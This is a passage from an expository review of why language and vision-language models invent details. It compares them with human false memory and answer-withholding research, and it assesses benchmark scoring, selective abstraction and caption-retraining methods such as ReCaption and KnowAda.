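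The close match depends on the choice of human figure. The 55% from Roediger and McDermott's experiments is how often people recalled the missing word without a prompt. When asked whether a word had been on the list, which is closer to what the threshold does, people accepted 72% to 81% of the missing words. They also accepted 11% of unrelated words, while the threshold let none through. A more lenient threshold would have let through more of the missing words, possibly many more.

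The system also doesn't remember anything in the usual sense. The vectors for "sleep" and "bed" are similar whether or not anyone has presented a list. The system stores the studied words exactly, and the false "memories" come from a rule that treats similar words as the same. A rule that accepted only identical vectors would make no errors.

The result shows that similarity of meaning could be enough to produce the illusion, as fuzzy-trace theory proposes. It doesn't support the source-monitoring account, because the system never has the thought "sleep" and so cannot mistake it for a word on the list. The result may also help explain why large language models do so well on the test. Their internal vectors also reflect similar meanings, but when the list is in the conversation, they can search it for the exact word.

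### Human memory as a generative network

The strongest case for a shared mechanism comes from neuroscience. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) simulates human memory with two artificial networks. The first represents the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. This network can store an image after a single exposure, and it replays its stored images to train the second network, much as the brain seems to replay experiences during rest. The second network learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and to rebuild the image from them.

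In the fuller version of their model, a new memory combines general expectations with specific details. Let x be the original image and x̂ the version that the second network rebuilds from the latent variables. The memory contains the latent variables and every pixel for which

|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| > τ,

where τ is a threshold for surprise. During recall, the stored pixels replace the corresponding ones in x̂, and the rest of the image comes from expectation. The finished image does not show which pixels came from which source.

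Suppose the network predicts that a jacket is black. If the jacket is bright yellow, the difference is above the threshold, so the memory keeps the yellow. If it is navy, the difference may be too small to store, in which case the recalled jacket will be black. Raising the threshold saves space but makes the recalled image more typical and less accurate.

The simulations reproduce several errors that people make. Handwritten digits become more typical when the network recalls them. It recalls close-up scenes with a wider view and distant scenes with a narrower one. An ambiguous shape stored with the concept "cube" later looks more like a cube. When the network recalls a word list, especially a long one, it also often adds a word that was not on the list.

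In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) extend the approach to stories, using the language model Mistral 7B to rebuild them. They compress each story into a vector that takes up the space of a single token. In one story, a woman called Jane oversleeps on her first day at a new job and arrives an hour late. Working from the compressed vector, Mistral correctly recalled that she overslept and arrived late, but added that she had trouble finding the office and got lost. The cause of this partial confabulation is partly known, because the researchers had removed most of the detail by compressing the story.

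The model's additions depended on its earlier training. Spens and Burgess trained copies of Mistral on Wikipedia articles about different subjects, and then on "The War of the Ghosts", a story that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used to study memory. When the copy trained on health articles retold the story, it added a doctor who bandaged a man's wound. The copy trained on sport had the men play football.

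These simulations are good evidence that a network trained to predict or rebuild its input can preserve the gist of an event while inventing typical details, but they don't show that human memory works this way. Spens and Burgess do not argue that language models mirror the brain, and they point out that Mistral forgot old stories faster than people would. They also suggest that people may need details unique to an event to be confident they remember it, because an event could feel familiar even if it was only imagined.

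The 2024 model also differs from vision-language models in that it is designed to store surprising details, and people tend to remember odd objects well. Vision-language models often miss such details, as Alzahrani and colleagues' counting test showed. They usually have no step that compares a picture with the model's predictions and keeps the differences.

### Memory or misperception?

All these comparisons with memory face the objection that people in a memory experiment can no longer see the office or hear the words, while a model can use the image vectors for every word of its description. If it calls a navy jacket black, it may have misperceived the colour. The networks in Spens and Burgess's simulations have to rebuild an image because they stored only part of it, and that reason does not seem to apply to a model that still has the image.

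Illusory conjunctions, a kind of human misperception, offer a rival comparison. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt (1982) showed people coloured shapes and numbers for about a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that cut short further processing of the display. People sometimes matched a colour from the display with the wrong shape, such as reporting a green triangle when the green shape was a circle. These errors are more common when the objects are close together.

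Treisman explained illusory conjunctions with feature integration theory. The visual system detects colours, shapes and other features separately, and attention to a location then joins the features found there. If people have too little time or are attending to something else, they may combine the features wrongly. Kristjánsson and Egeth (2020) write that later research has sometimes supported the theory and sometimes corrected it. The Psychonomic Society's *It all comes down to objects* notes that some researchers have denied that attention joins features.

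When a model gives a car the colour of a nearby van, the error is more like an illusory conjunction than a false memory, because the wrong colour is in the picture and the error doesn't depend on an expectation about the car. False memories are a better comparison when a model reports two ears on a rabbit with four, since the wrong number comes from what rabbits usually look like.

Even for swapped colours, the comparison is not exact, because similar errors may have different causes. People swap colours mainly when the display is brief or their attention is divided, and they can usually correct the error by looking again. A model can make the same error even though the image vectors are available throughout.

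### Where the visual information is lost

The objection is weaker than it seems, because the language model works from vectors rather than from the image itself. In the usual design, an encoder produces these vectors before the model starts to write. A person unsure of a jacket's colour can look more closely, but the model can only use the same vectors again, unless it has a tool for enlarging part of the picture. If the vectors contain little information about the jacket, the model has to fill in the colour from a compressed record, much as in Spens and Burgess's simulations.

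Information can also reach the language model without affecting its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study of materials, a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors accepted fewer false materials than the model did. Such an error is more like failing to retrieve a memory than failing to see, because the model has some of the evidence it needs but does not use it.

The boundary between perception and memory isn't sharp in people either. Treisman and Schmidt's participants described the display after it had disappeared, so they had to rely briefly on memory. Treisman's theory also allows that people may join features correctly and then lose the links between them as the memory fades.

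To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could make an image gradually less clear and record the errors in the model's descriptions. If models reconstruct what they can't see, they should replace details with more typical ones, such as describing a navy jacket as black. If they combine features wrongly, they should give the jacket colours from other objects in the picture.

As Leng and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "yellow" and "green" became more likely in the model's descriptions. This seems to fit reconstruction, but the photograph also showed other fruit, which could have supplied those colours. A better test would use pictures in which the object's usual colour does not appear anywhere.

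## When do people and models give a vaguer answer instead of inventing?

Someone who remembers a jacket but not its colour can leave the colour out or say only that the jacket was dark. People do both, and how often depends partly on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Language models can also leave out a detail or make it less specific, but most of the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for that.

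### Whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, describe how people decide whether to report something they remember:

1. The person retrieves the best answer that comes to mind.
2. They judge how likely it is to be right, which Koriat and Goldsmith call monitoring.
3. They give the answer if this probability reaches a criterion, and withhold it otherwise. The criterion depends on the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones.

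Koriat and Goldsmith score the result in two ways. Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that are right, and quantity is the share of all questions that the person answers correctly. A witness who correctly names three of the five people at a scene has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy falls to 75% but quantity stays the same. For image descriptions, the closest equivalents are precision and coverage.

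Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − c(1 − p)

by giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer costs 1 point, answering pays when confidence is above 50%. If it costs 10 points, confidence has to be above 91%. If it costs nothing, every guess is worth making.

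To see how people respond to such payoffs, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and rate their confidence. They then took the test again for money, and could skip questions. Everyone earned one shekel for each right answer, but a wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten. The table gives the results for students who had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list:

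| Condition | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer everything | 47% | 47% |
| Could skip, wrong answers cost 1 shekel | 76% | 38% |
| Could skip, wrong answers cost 10 shekels | 88% | 39% |

The students who faced the higher penalty had known more of the answers to begin with, so in the unadjusted results the penalty appears to have improved accuracy without lowering quantity. After adjusting for this difference and including the students who chose from a list, the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered quantity from 45% to 39%.

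The students' choices imply average criteria of 61% for the low penalty and 84% for the high one, while the formula gives 50% and 91%. The students adjusted to the penalty in the right direction, but not far enough. These estimates are upper bounds, so the true criteria may be lower, which would put the students with the low penalty closer to the ideal and those with the high penalty further from it.

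Withholding answers helps only people who can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with "deceptive" ones, which tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. For example, many people asked for the capital of Australia say Sydney. Being able to skip questions raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones. The students needed 50% accuracy to break even, because the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one.

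The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore tested students on ordinary but very hard questions. Letting students skip questions still raised the accuracy of their answers, from 11% to 63%.

The ability that matters here is telling right answers from wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution. It differs from calibration. Someone who is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. If they instead gave every right answer a confidence of 41% and every wrong one 40%, they would be badly calibrated but could screen out all the errors by setting the criterion between the two.

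### How specific to be

People can also keep an answer but make it less specific. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied how people choose this level of detail, or grain size. They asked 40 students for dates, ages and other numbers, and had them answer each question with both a narrow range and a wide one. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, the ranges were two years and ten years. The students then chose which answer to give as if they were expert witnesses before a government committee.

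The narrow answers were right 32% of the time and the wide ones 75%. The students chose the narrow answer for 41% of the questions, and 59% of all the answers they chose were right. The narrow answer was right half the time when they chose it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they chose the wide one. So they tended to be specific when they had better reason to be, though they still made many mistakes.

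In a later experiment, a correct wide answer earned one shekel and any wrong answer cost one. A correct narrow answer earned five shekels on half the questions and two on the rest. Students chose the narrow answer for 29% of the five-shekel questions and 19% of the two-shekel ones.

They seem to have given the narrow answer if they were confident enough in it and the wide one otherwise. This rule correctly predicted about 90% of their choices, while a rule that compared their confidence in the two answers predicted 76%. The confidence threshold that best fitted their choices was 74% for the two-shekel questions and 58% for the five-shekel ones.

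The students were too cautious, judging by their own confidence. If f is a student's confidence in the narrow answer and w is their confidence in the wide one, the expected earnings on a five-shekel question are 6f − 1 for the narrow answer and 2w − 1 for the wide one. The narrow answer is better whenever f is more than a third of w, so 34% confidence in it would always have been enough. But they were also overconfident in their narrow answers, which makes some caution sensible. On the two-shekel questions, they earned an average of 9.2 shekels, barely more than the 8.9 they would have earned by always giving the wide answer.

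A penalty can make a vaguer answer the best choice for a description too. Suppose an observer is 50% sure that a jacket is navy and 95% sure that it is dark. If right, "navy" earns 1 point and "dark" earns 0.4, because it is less informative. The expected scores are:

| Cost of a wrong detail | "Navy" | "Dark" | No colour given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
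| 3 points | −1.00 | 0.23 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong details, the specific guess has the highest expected score. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.27 points, "dark" becomes the better answer.

People also make their reports vaguer outside such games. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people described a filmed robbery either soon after watching it or 40 days later. Both sets of reports were about 90% accurate and contained the same number of statements. The later ones were less specific, so a count of errors alone would not have shown how much people had forgotten.

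A rule based only on confidence would allow answers that are true but useless. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is probably right, but too wide to plan with. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore add a second criterion, a minimum level of informativeness. Sometimes no answer meets both criteria, and a person who has to answer must either risk being wrong or give an answer too vague to help.

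### Do tests teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models invent answers partly because common tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so c is zero in the formula above. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a partly invented answer.

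The same scoring discourages vague answers. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a bluffer who is asked for a date writes "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If the test accepts only the exact date, the vague answer gets no credit even when it is true.

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. For a threshold of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.

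Test scoring cannot fully explain why models invent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, which scoring then makes more common. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to early training, before any test. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their argument published in *Nature*, also names one-off details as a source of unavoidable errors.

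It is also unclear how much tests affect what models do. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing gives the best expected score, but not that this is why models guess. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A test can change a model only if developers use the scores to train it or to choose between versions. To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is penalized for wrong answers.

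Changing how tests are scored would leave other incentives in place. Many models learn from human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Instructions that let a model decline to answer don't always help. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. But the models Kim and colleagues tested confabulated far less often when the instructions allowed "I don't know".

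When describing images, a model can improve its CHAIR score by saying less, but it can raise its coverage score in *CAPEval* by guessing, because wrong details count towards coverage. The argument about guessing therefore applies less clearly to captions than to exam questions, and depends on which scores a developer tries to improve.

### Replacing doubtful details with vaguer ones

Some methods make a model's answer less specific after it has written it. One of these, selective abstraction, comes from Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, and works as follows:

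1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into single claims.
3. It states its confidence in each claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each.
5. A selection rule keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
6. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

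A model that is unsure whether Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897 might write "in July 1897" or "in 1897". This way of choosing how precise to be is close to the one that the students Goldsmith and colleagues tested seem to have used, but with more than two levels of precision to choose from.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

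I(c) = 1 − log(number of things that fit the claim) / log(number of things of that type)

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information.

They tested the method on five models, including GPT-5.2, with requests for 183 biographies and 76 long answers on other subjects. For a range of thresholds, they plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information retained, then measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. On average, the area was 21% smaller for biographies and 13% smaller for the other subjects than when they deleted the doubtful claims instead.

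Some of that advantage follows from the scoring, because making a claim vaguer keeps some of its information and makes it more likely to be true, while deleting it keeps none. The size of the gain therefore depends on how much information a vague claim is credited with, which the Wikidata counts estimate only roughly.

A stricter comparison let the model revise each doubtful claim as it liked, which could also produce vaguer claims. Selective abstraction still did better, but only by 7% to 8% on average, and it did very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. Asking the model to match its level of detail to its confidence as it wrote was much less effective. At the same level of retained information, the share of wrong claims was about 12 points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for other subjects.

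Goren and colleagues choose the method's threshold with a procedure based on conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that use a sample of checked cases to control how often a system is wrong. For each claim in the sample, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is true, which is zero if the original claim was true.

Suppose these values are 0 for six of ten claims and 30%, 60%, 70% and 90% for the other four. To allow one error in ten, a user would set the threshold at 70%, which makes nine claims true and leaves one false. In tests with larger samples, the error rates on new answers were usually close to the target.

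*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims as more general ones, and its experiments show that a model can learn to do this through further training. Caption researchers have similarly tried making the training captions less specific. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers the model towards whole answers whose claims score well. These answers were more useful than ones with the doubtful claims filtered out afterwards, especially when the claims depended on one another. For example, if a filter removes the claim that a bus is red, a later sentence about "the red paint" no longer makes sense.

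A conformal guarantee can hold even if the confidence scores are poor, but the answers then have to be much vaguer to meet the target. The guarantee applies to the average over many similar requests, so a user cannot use it to determine whether the colour of one particular jacket is right.

These three studies tested text answers. A similar method for image descriptions could replace "navy jacket" with "dark jacket", much as some classifiers answer "dog" when they are unsure about "golden retriever". It would need a different measure of information, because a database of people and places can't be used to measure how informative a jacket's colour is. It would also help only if the wrong detail was close to the right one. "Dark" is true of a navy jacket that the model described as black, but "bluish" is still wrong for a red car that the model described as blue because of a nearby van.

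Making a description vaguer so that it is more reliable may remove the detail the user wanted. Goren and colleagues found that people and judge models generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model that wrote them. Those preferences concern factual writing. Someone using a description to find a coat in a crowded cloakroom might prefer an uncertain "navy" to a safe "dark", especially if the model says that it is unsure.

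### Does confidence track single details?

All these methods need confidence scores that are lower for wrong details than for right ones. The wording of an ordinary answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Someone who used hedging to tell which of two answers was wrong would be right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

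The same study included questions that left out necessary context, which models usually filled in without comment. Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 (6%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Models hedged wrong answers to these questions about as often as they hedged wrong answers to complete questions.

Asking a model directly for its confidence works better than relying on its wording. Goren and colleagues found that stated confidence balanced errors and information better than scores based on the model's token probabilities. But their method leaves a false claim unchanged if the model is highly confident in it.

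Confidence may be least reliable for specific details. In one of Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments, students were on average 45% confident in their narrow answers, but only 28% of those were right. They were 71% confident in their wide answers, and 65% of those were right. At the same level of confidence, a wide answer was about 26 points more likely to be right than a narrow one. If models have a similar bias, using one confidence threshold for every version of a claim will keep too many specific details. Developers could set a separate threshold for each level of detail to correct for this.

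Confidence may also fail as a signal when an error comes from recognising something. In Cheang and colleagues' study, errors such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago were hard to detect. As with the answer "Sydney", the model has a strong association to draw on, so neither a penalty nor a vaguer alternative is likely to stop it from giving the wrong detail.

For images, the evidence depends on how researchers obtain the confidence score. When Lee and colleagues tested whether objects were present, they detected invented objects much better by asking about each object separately than by using the probability of the object's name. For colours, Zhang and colleagues' correction only made the models stricter, so a higher confidence threshold would probably remove many correct colours along with the wrong ones.

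## What does training on rewritten captions change?

Models learn how detailed a description should be from the captions they train on, so researchers have tried to reduce invented details by rewriting those captions, with results that depend on the method. When ChatGPT rewrote captions without seeing the pictures, some models stopped answering "yes" to every question, but one began to accept more false details. Removing caption details that a model could not make out reduced errors, but usually reduced correct details too. Training on captions that people had checked against the pictures made descriptions more complete, though not always more accurate.

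### New captions from a list of keywords

Wang and colleagues called their 2023 method ReCaption. They took 500 captioned images from a dataset that the developers of MiniGPT-4 had put together. ChatGPT then processed each caption in two stages:

1. It listed the verbs, nouns and adjectives in the caption.
2. It wrote a new caption containing those words. It did this five times, with enough randomness that the versions differed.

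They gave four models extra training on the 2,500 new captions. The training loss adds up over all images i and all rewrites j:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ −log p(caption j of image i | image i)

ChatGPT never saw the photographs, so anything it added to the keywords was a guess. The keyword list also doesn't show which words belong together. If the original caption mentioned a red car and a blue van, ChatGPT would receive "red", "blue", "car" and "van", and could write about a blue car. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how the keywords relate to one another. The rewriting can therefore introduce the kinds of error that the training is meant to remove.

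The researchers expected training on rewritten captions to help because all five captions of an image share the same keywords. A keyword counts five times in the loss, while a detail that ChatGPT added to one version counts only once. If the added details vary at random, a model gains little by learning any of them. But ChatGPT is more likely to add some details than others, and if it describes the sky as blue in all five versions, that detail counts as much as a keyword.

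### Fewer false "yes" answers, but not in every model

On POPE, half of the questions have the answer "yes", so the false-yes rate follows from the published scores:

false-yes rate = recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy

Most of the published scores on FGHE, the smaller test of details, do not fit the even split that the paper describes, so the rates below come from reconstructed question counts. The table shows each rate before and after training on the rewritten captions.

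| Model | POPE: hit rate | POPE: false-yes rate | FGHE: hit rate | FGHE: false-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 100% → 92.8% | 100% → 69.1% | 100% → 90% | 98% → 61% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% → 93.9% | 100% → 69.1% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| mPLUG-Owl | 94.3% → 94.6% | 75.6% → 71.0% | 84% → 86% | 83% → 69% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.0% → 39.7% | 23.5% → 24.3% | 63% → 84% | 62% → 74% |

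LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT improved most on POPE, although they still accepted about seven in ten absent objects. Their response bias clearly changed, but it is harder to tell whether their sensitivity did, because the answers of a model that always answers "yes" give no evidence of what it can distinguish. After training, LLaVA's d′ was about 0.96. A model with a similar d′ but an extreme bias towards "yes" (a c of −4, for example) would most likely have answered "yes" to all 3,000 questions, as LLaVA did before training. LLaVA may therefore already have been able to distinguish present objects from absent ones.

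The results for the other two models are easier to interpret. In mPLUG-Owl, d′ rose from 0.89 to 1.05 and bias hardly changed, so the small drop in false "yes" answers reflects either slightly better sensitivity or chance. In MiniGPT-4, d′ rose from 0.25 to 0.44, but its bias also shifted toward "yes", and its rate of false "yes" answers did not fall.

On questions about details, MiniGPT-4 accepted more false claims after training on rewritten captions (25 of 34, up from 21). Its F1 score still rose by ten points because it also accepted more true claims (41 of 49, up from 31). Wang and colleagues count this as a reduction in hallucination, but the sample is small and the results don't show that MiniGPT-4 became less likely to accept an invented detail.

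MultiModal-GPT's FGHE scores from before and after the training are not comparable because they do not seem to come from the same questions. The earlier scores fit a test of 139 questions, 61 of which have the answer "no". The later scores fit only a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

Wang and colleagues also report that F1 rose more for attributes and behaviours than for relations between objects, perhaps because the rewritten captions contained more verbs and adjectives. All three gains were largest in MiniGPT-4, where they partly reflect the extra "yes" answers. For free descriptions, the researchers give only examples, such as a better caption for the photograph of the two aeroplanes. They did not count the errors in these descriptions, so it is unclear whether the models invented fewer details.

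### Did the rewriting cause the change?

Any extra training might have moved LLaVA away from its constant "yes". The obvious control is a model trained for equally long on the 500 original captions, but the paper does not clearly report one. One chart includes a condition called "Original", which Wang and colleagues describe as MiniGPT-4 without rewriting. That could mean extra training on the original captions or no extra training. A second chart shows F1 during training with and without ReCaption, but the paper does not explain what the model without ReCaption was trained on.

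The ReCaption paper compares its method with a simpler one, in which ChatGPT received the whole caption and was told to rewrite it. The simpler method improved MiniGPT-4 only a little. Since it also involved extra training on ChatGPT's prose, that training alone probably doesn't explain the larger gain from ReCaption. But the simpler method may have produced fewer versions of each caption, which could explain some of the difference, since scores on FGHE rose with the number of versions.

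The paper's training settings are also hard to reconcile. Twenty passes through 2,500 captions in batches of 256 take about 200 steps, but the paper describes a warm-up phase of 2,000 steps. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess how long the training lasted.

### Removing what the model cannot see

Yanuka and colleagues changed the captions to suit the model that would learn from them. Their method, KnowAda, starts from the hypothesis that a caption can be too detailed for a small model. If a model cannot make out a detail, training forces it to predict that detail anyway. KnowAda works as follows:

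1. Gemini reads a caption and writes questions that the caption answers, typically about 13.
2. The model that is going to be trained looks at the image and answers each question ten times.
3. Gemini marks the answers against the caption.
4. Gemini rewrites the caption, removing or blurring the details that the model too often got wrong.

The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

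difficulty = wrong answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A detail counts as unknown if its difficulty is above a threshold T. In the main example, a caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked beneath it. The model failed to name the monorail in four of ten attempts and got the number of limousines wrong in six. With T at 50%, the rewritten caption keeps the monorail but changes "three limousines" to "vehicles". The paper says both details would be unknown at a threshold of 70%, but by its own formula both would be known.

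The main experiments used a much stricter threshold of 20%, so a detail stayed only if the model got it right at least eight times in ten. That rule would have removed even "monorail". Human-written captions shrank from an average of 122 words to between 81 and 84. Only about half of the unknown questions were the same across the three models, so each model needed its own set of captions.

The next table compares models trained on the original captions with models trained on the adapted ones. The first two percentages come from people who checked the claims against the photographs.

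| Model | Who wrote the original captions | Contradicted claims | Coverage | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | People | 33.4% → 17.1% | 48.1% → 31.8% | 109 → 55 |
| LLaVA-7B | Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 65.3% → 47.4% | 79 → 54 |
| TinyLLaVA | People | 51.8% → 34.5% | 31.4% → 22.5% | 100 → 53 |
| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 40.8% → 40.9% | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma | People | 20.4% → 18.3% | 43.2% → 38.9% | 62 → 65 |
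| PaliGemma | Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 67.8% → 61.2% | 72 → 54 |

For LLaVA-7B and captions written by people, training on the adapted captions halved both the share of contradicted claims and the length of the descriptions. For every 100 claims in the reference captions, the model originally got 48 right and made 33 false claims. After training on the adapted captions, it got 32 right and made 11 false claims. It lost a third of its correct claims and two thirds of its false ones, whereas dropping claims at random would have reduced both by about the same proportion.

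Yanuka and colleagues found that errors become more frequent towards the end of a description, so a model that stops earlier will avoid more errors than if the same amount of text were cut at random. It can do this without having learned which details it could see.

PaliGemma's results support the suspicion that length matters. When it trained on captions written by people, its descriptions did not get shorter, and the share of contradicted claims fell by only two points, which could be chance with 20 images per model. But length is not the only factor, because when PaliGemma trained on Gemini's captions, its descriptions became a quarter shorter and the error rate still hardly changed. TinyLLaVA had the most favourable result, with far fewer errors and no loss of coverage when it trained on adapted versions of Gemini's captions.

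The choice of original captions also had a large effect on LLaVA-7B. A third of its claims were wrong after training on captions written by people, but only 19.3% were wrong after training on Gemini's unedited captions, nearly as low as the 17.1% with adapted human captions.

Yanuka and colleagues answer the objection about length by comparing KnowAda with two simpler ways to shorten captions. In one, they cut varying numbers of whole sentences. In the other, they asked Gemini to remove difficult details without telling it what the model could see. According to the automatic scores, LLaVA-7B balanced precision and coverage worse with either method than with KnowAda, at every threshold. These comparisons show that cutting sentences is a poor way to simplify a caption, but a closer control that removed random details did almost as well as KnowAda.

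In a larger test, PaliGemma was trained on 95,000 captions from another dataset. Adapting the captions lowered the share of contradicted claims from 44.1% to 35%, and coverage stayed at about 38% even though the descriptions were a third shorter. These results are better than PaliGemma's in the table, but they rely on automatic scoring, which gave PaliGemma much worse results than human raters did.

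### Why might unseen details teach a model to invent?

If the image vectors do not show whether there are two, three or four limousines, training still penalises the model for giving "three" a low probability. The model can lower that penalty only by learning which numbers usually appear in such captions. It also learns to give a number. If none of its training captions use "some vehicles", training does not teach it to write that when the view is poor.

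The best evidence for this idea comes from text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before training, they asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size and tested the model on different questions.

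The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Up to the point where it performed best on new questions, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because it had learned few of them. After that point, accuracy fell as it memorised more:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

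In the extreme case, the model trained only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. It then correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had always got right before this training, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, which suggests the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on its existing knowledge.

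According to the summary of Kang and colleagues' 2024 work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they learned for unfamiliar questions in training. If those answers were specific, the model gives a specific answer. If this also holds for images, a model trained on captions like "three limousines" would state a number whenever it could not count the cars, while one trained on "vehicles" would stay vague.

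Gekhman and colleagues also tested this remedy. They took a training set in which the model didn't know half the facts, and changed the answer for each unknown fact to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. KnowAda similarly increases precision but reduces coverage.

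The comparison between facts and pictures has limits. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and short answers, and treated any drop in accuracy as a sign of invention. The harm they found came mostly from long training, whereas LLaVA-7B was trained on its captions for only three passes and PaliGemma for 15. If memorising unknown details were the main cause of invention, PaliGemma should probably have gained more from their removal, but it gained less. This is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways, but it fits better with LLaVA-7B having learned a style of caption than with it having memorised particular details.

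### Captions corrected against the picture

In most later methods, a person or a model that can see the image corrects the captions. In *SC-Captioner*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe 6,500 photographs. Experts then removed its errors and added missing objects until each caption mentioned at least 80% of the objects in the picture. The table shows how training on these captions changed two models' descriptions of a different set of photographs.

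| Model | Object precision | Object coverage | Attribute precision | Attribute coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81% → 78% | 48% → 62% | 64% → 67% | 40% → 46% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84% → 80% | 57% → 63% | 70% → 69% | 43% → 48% |

These models described more of each picture, named slightly more objects that weren't there, and were about as accurate on attributes as before. KnowAda mostly had the opposite effect. Both results make sense if a model copies the level of detail in its training captions, whether or not it has become better at recognizing what is in a picture.

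The researchers also tried to teach the models to correct themselves. Asking an untrained model to revise its own caption did not help, so they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward went up when a revision added things from the expert caption or removed things that were not in it, and down when it did the reverse. In Qwen2-VL-7B, this raised object coverage from 62% to 66% while precision stayed at about 80%. When they left out the penalty for bad revisions, coverage rose a little further but precision fell to 77.5%.

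In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a caption for a video, an expert critiques it, and the model rewrites the caption to match the critique. The expert revises the critique until the caption is right. In one draft, a surfer started out kneeling and had a red patch on his shorts. The expert pointed out that he started in a crouch and that there was no patch, and the new caption corrected both errors.

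Rewriting can still alter details that the critique did not mention. In another of their examples, the draft gave one ice skater leggings with two white stripes and another skater leggings with three. The critique said that the second skater's leggings had no stripes, but it did not mention the first skater's. The final caption removed the second skater's stripes but gave the first skater three, a number that may be right but did not come from the critique.

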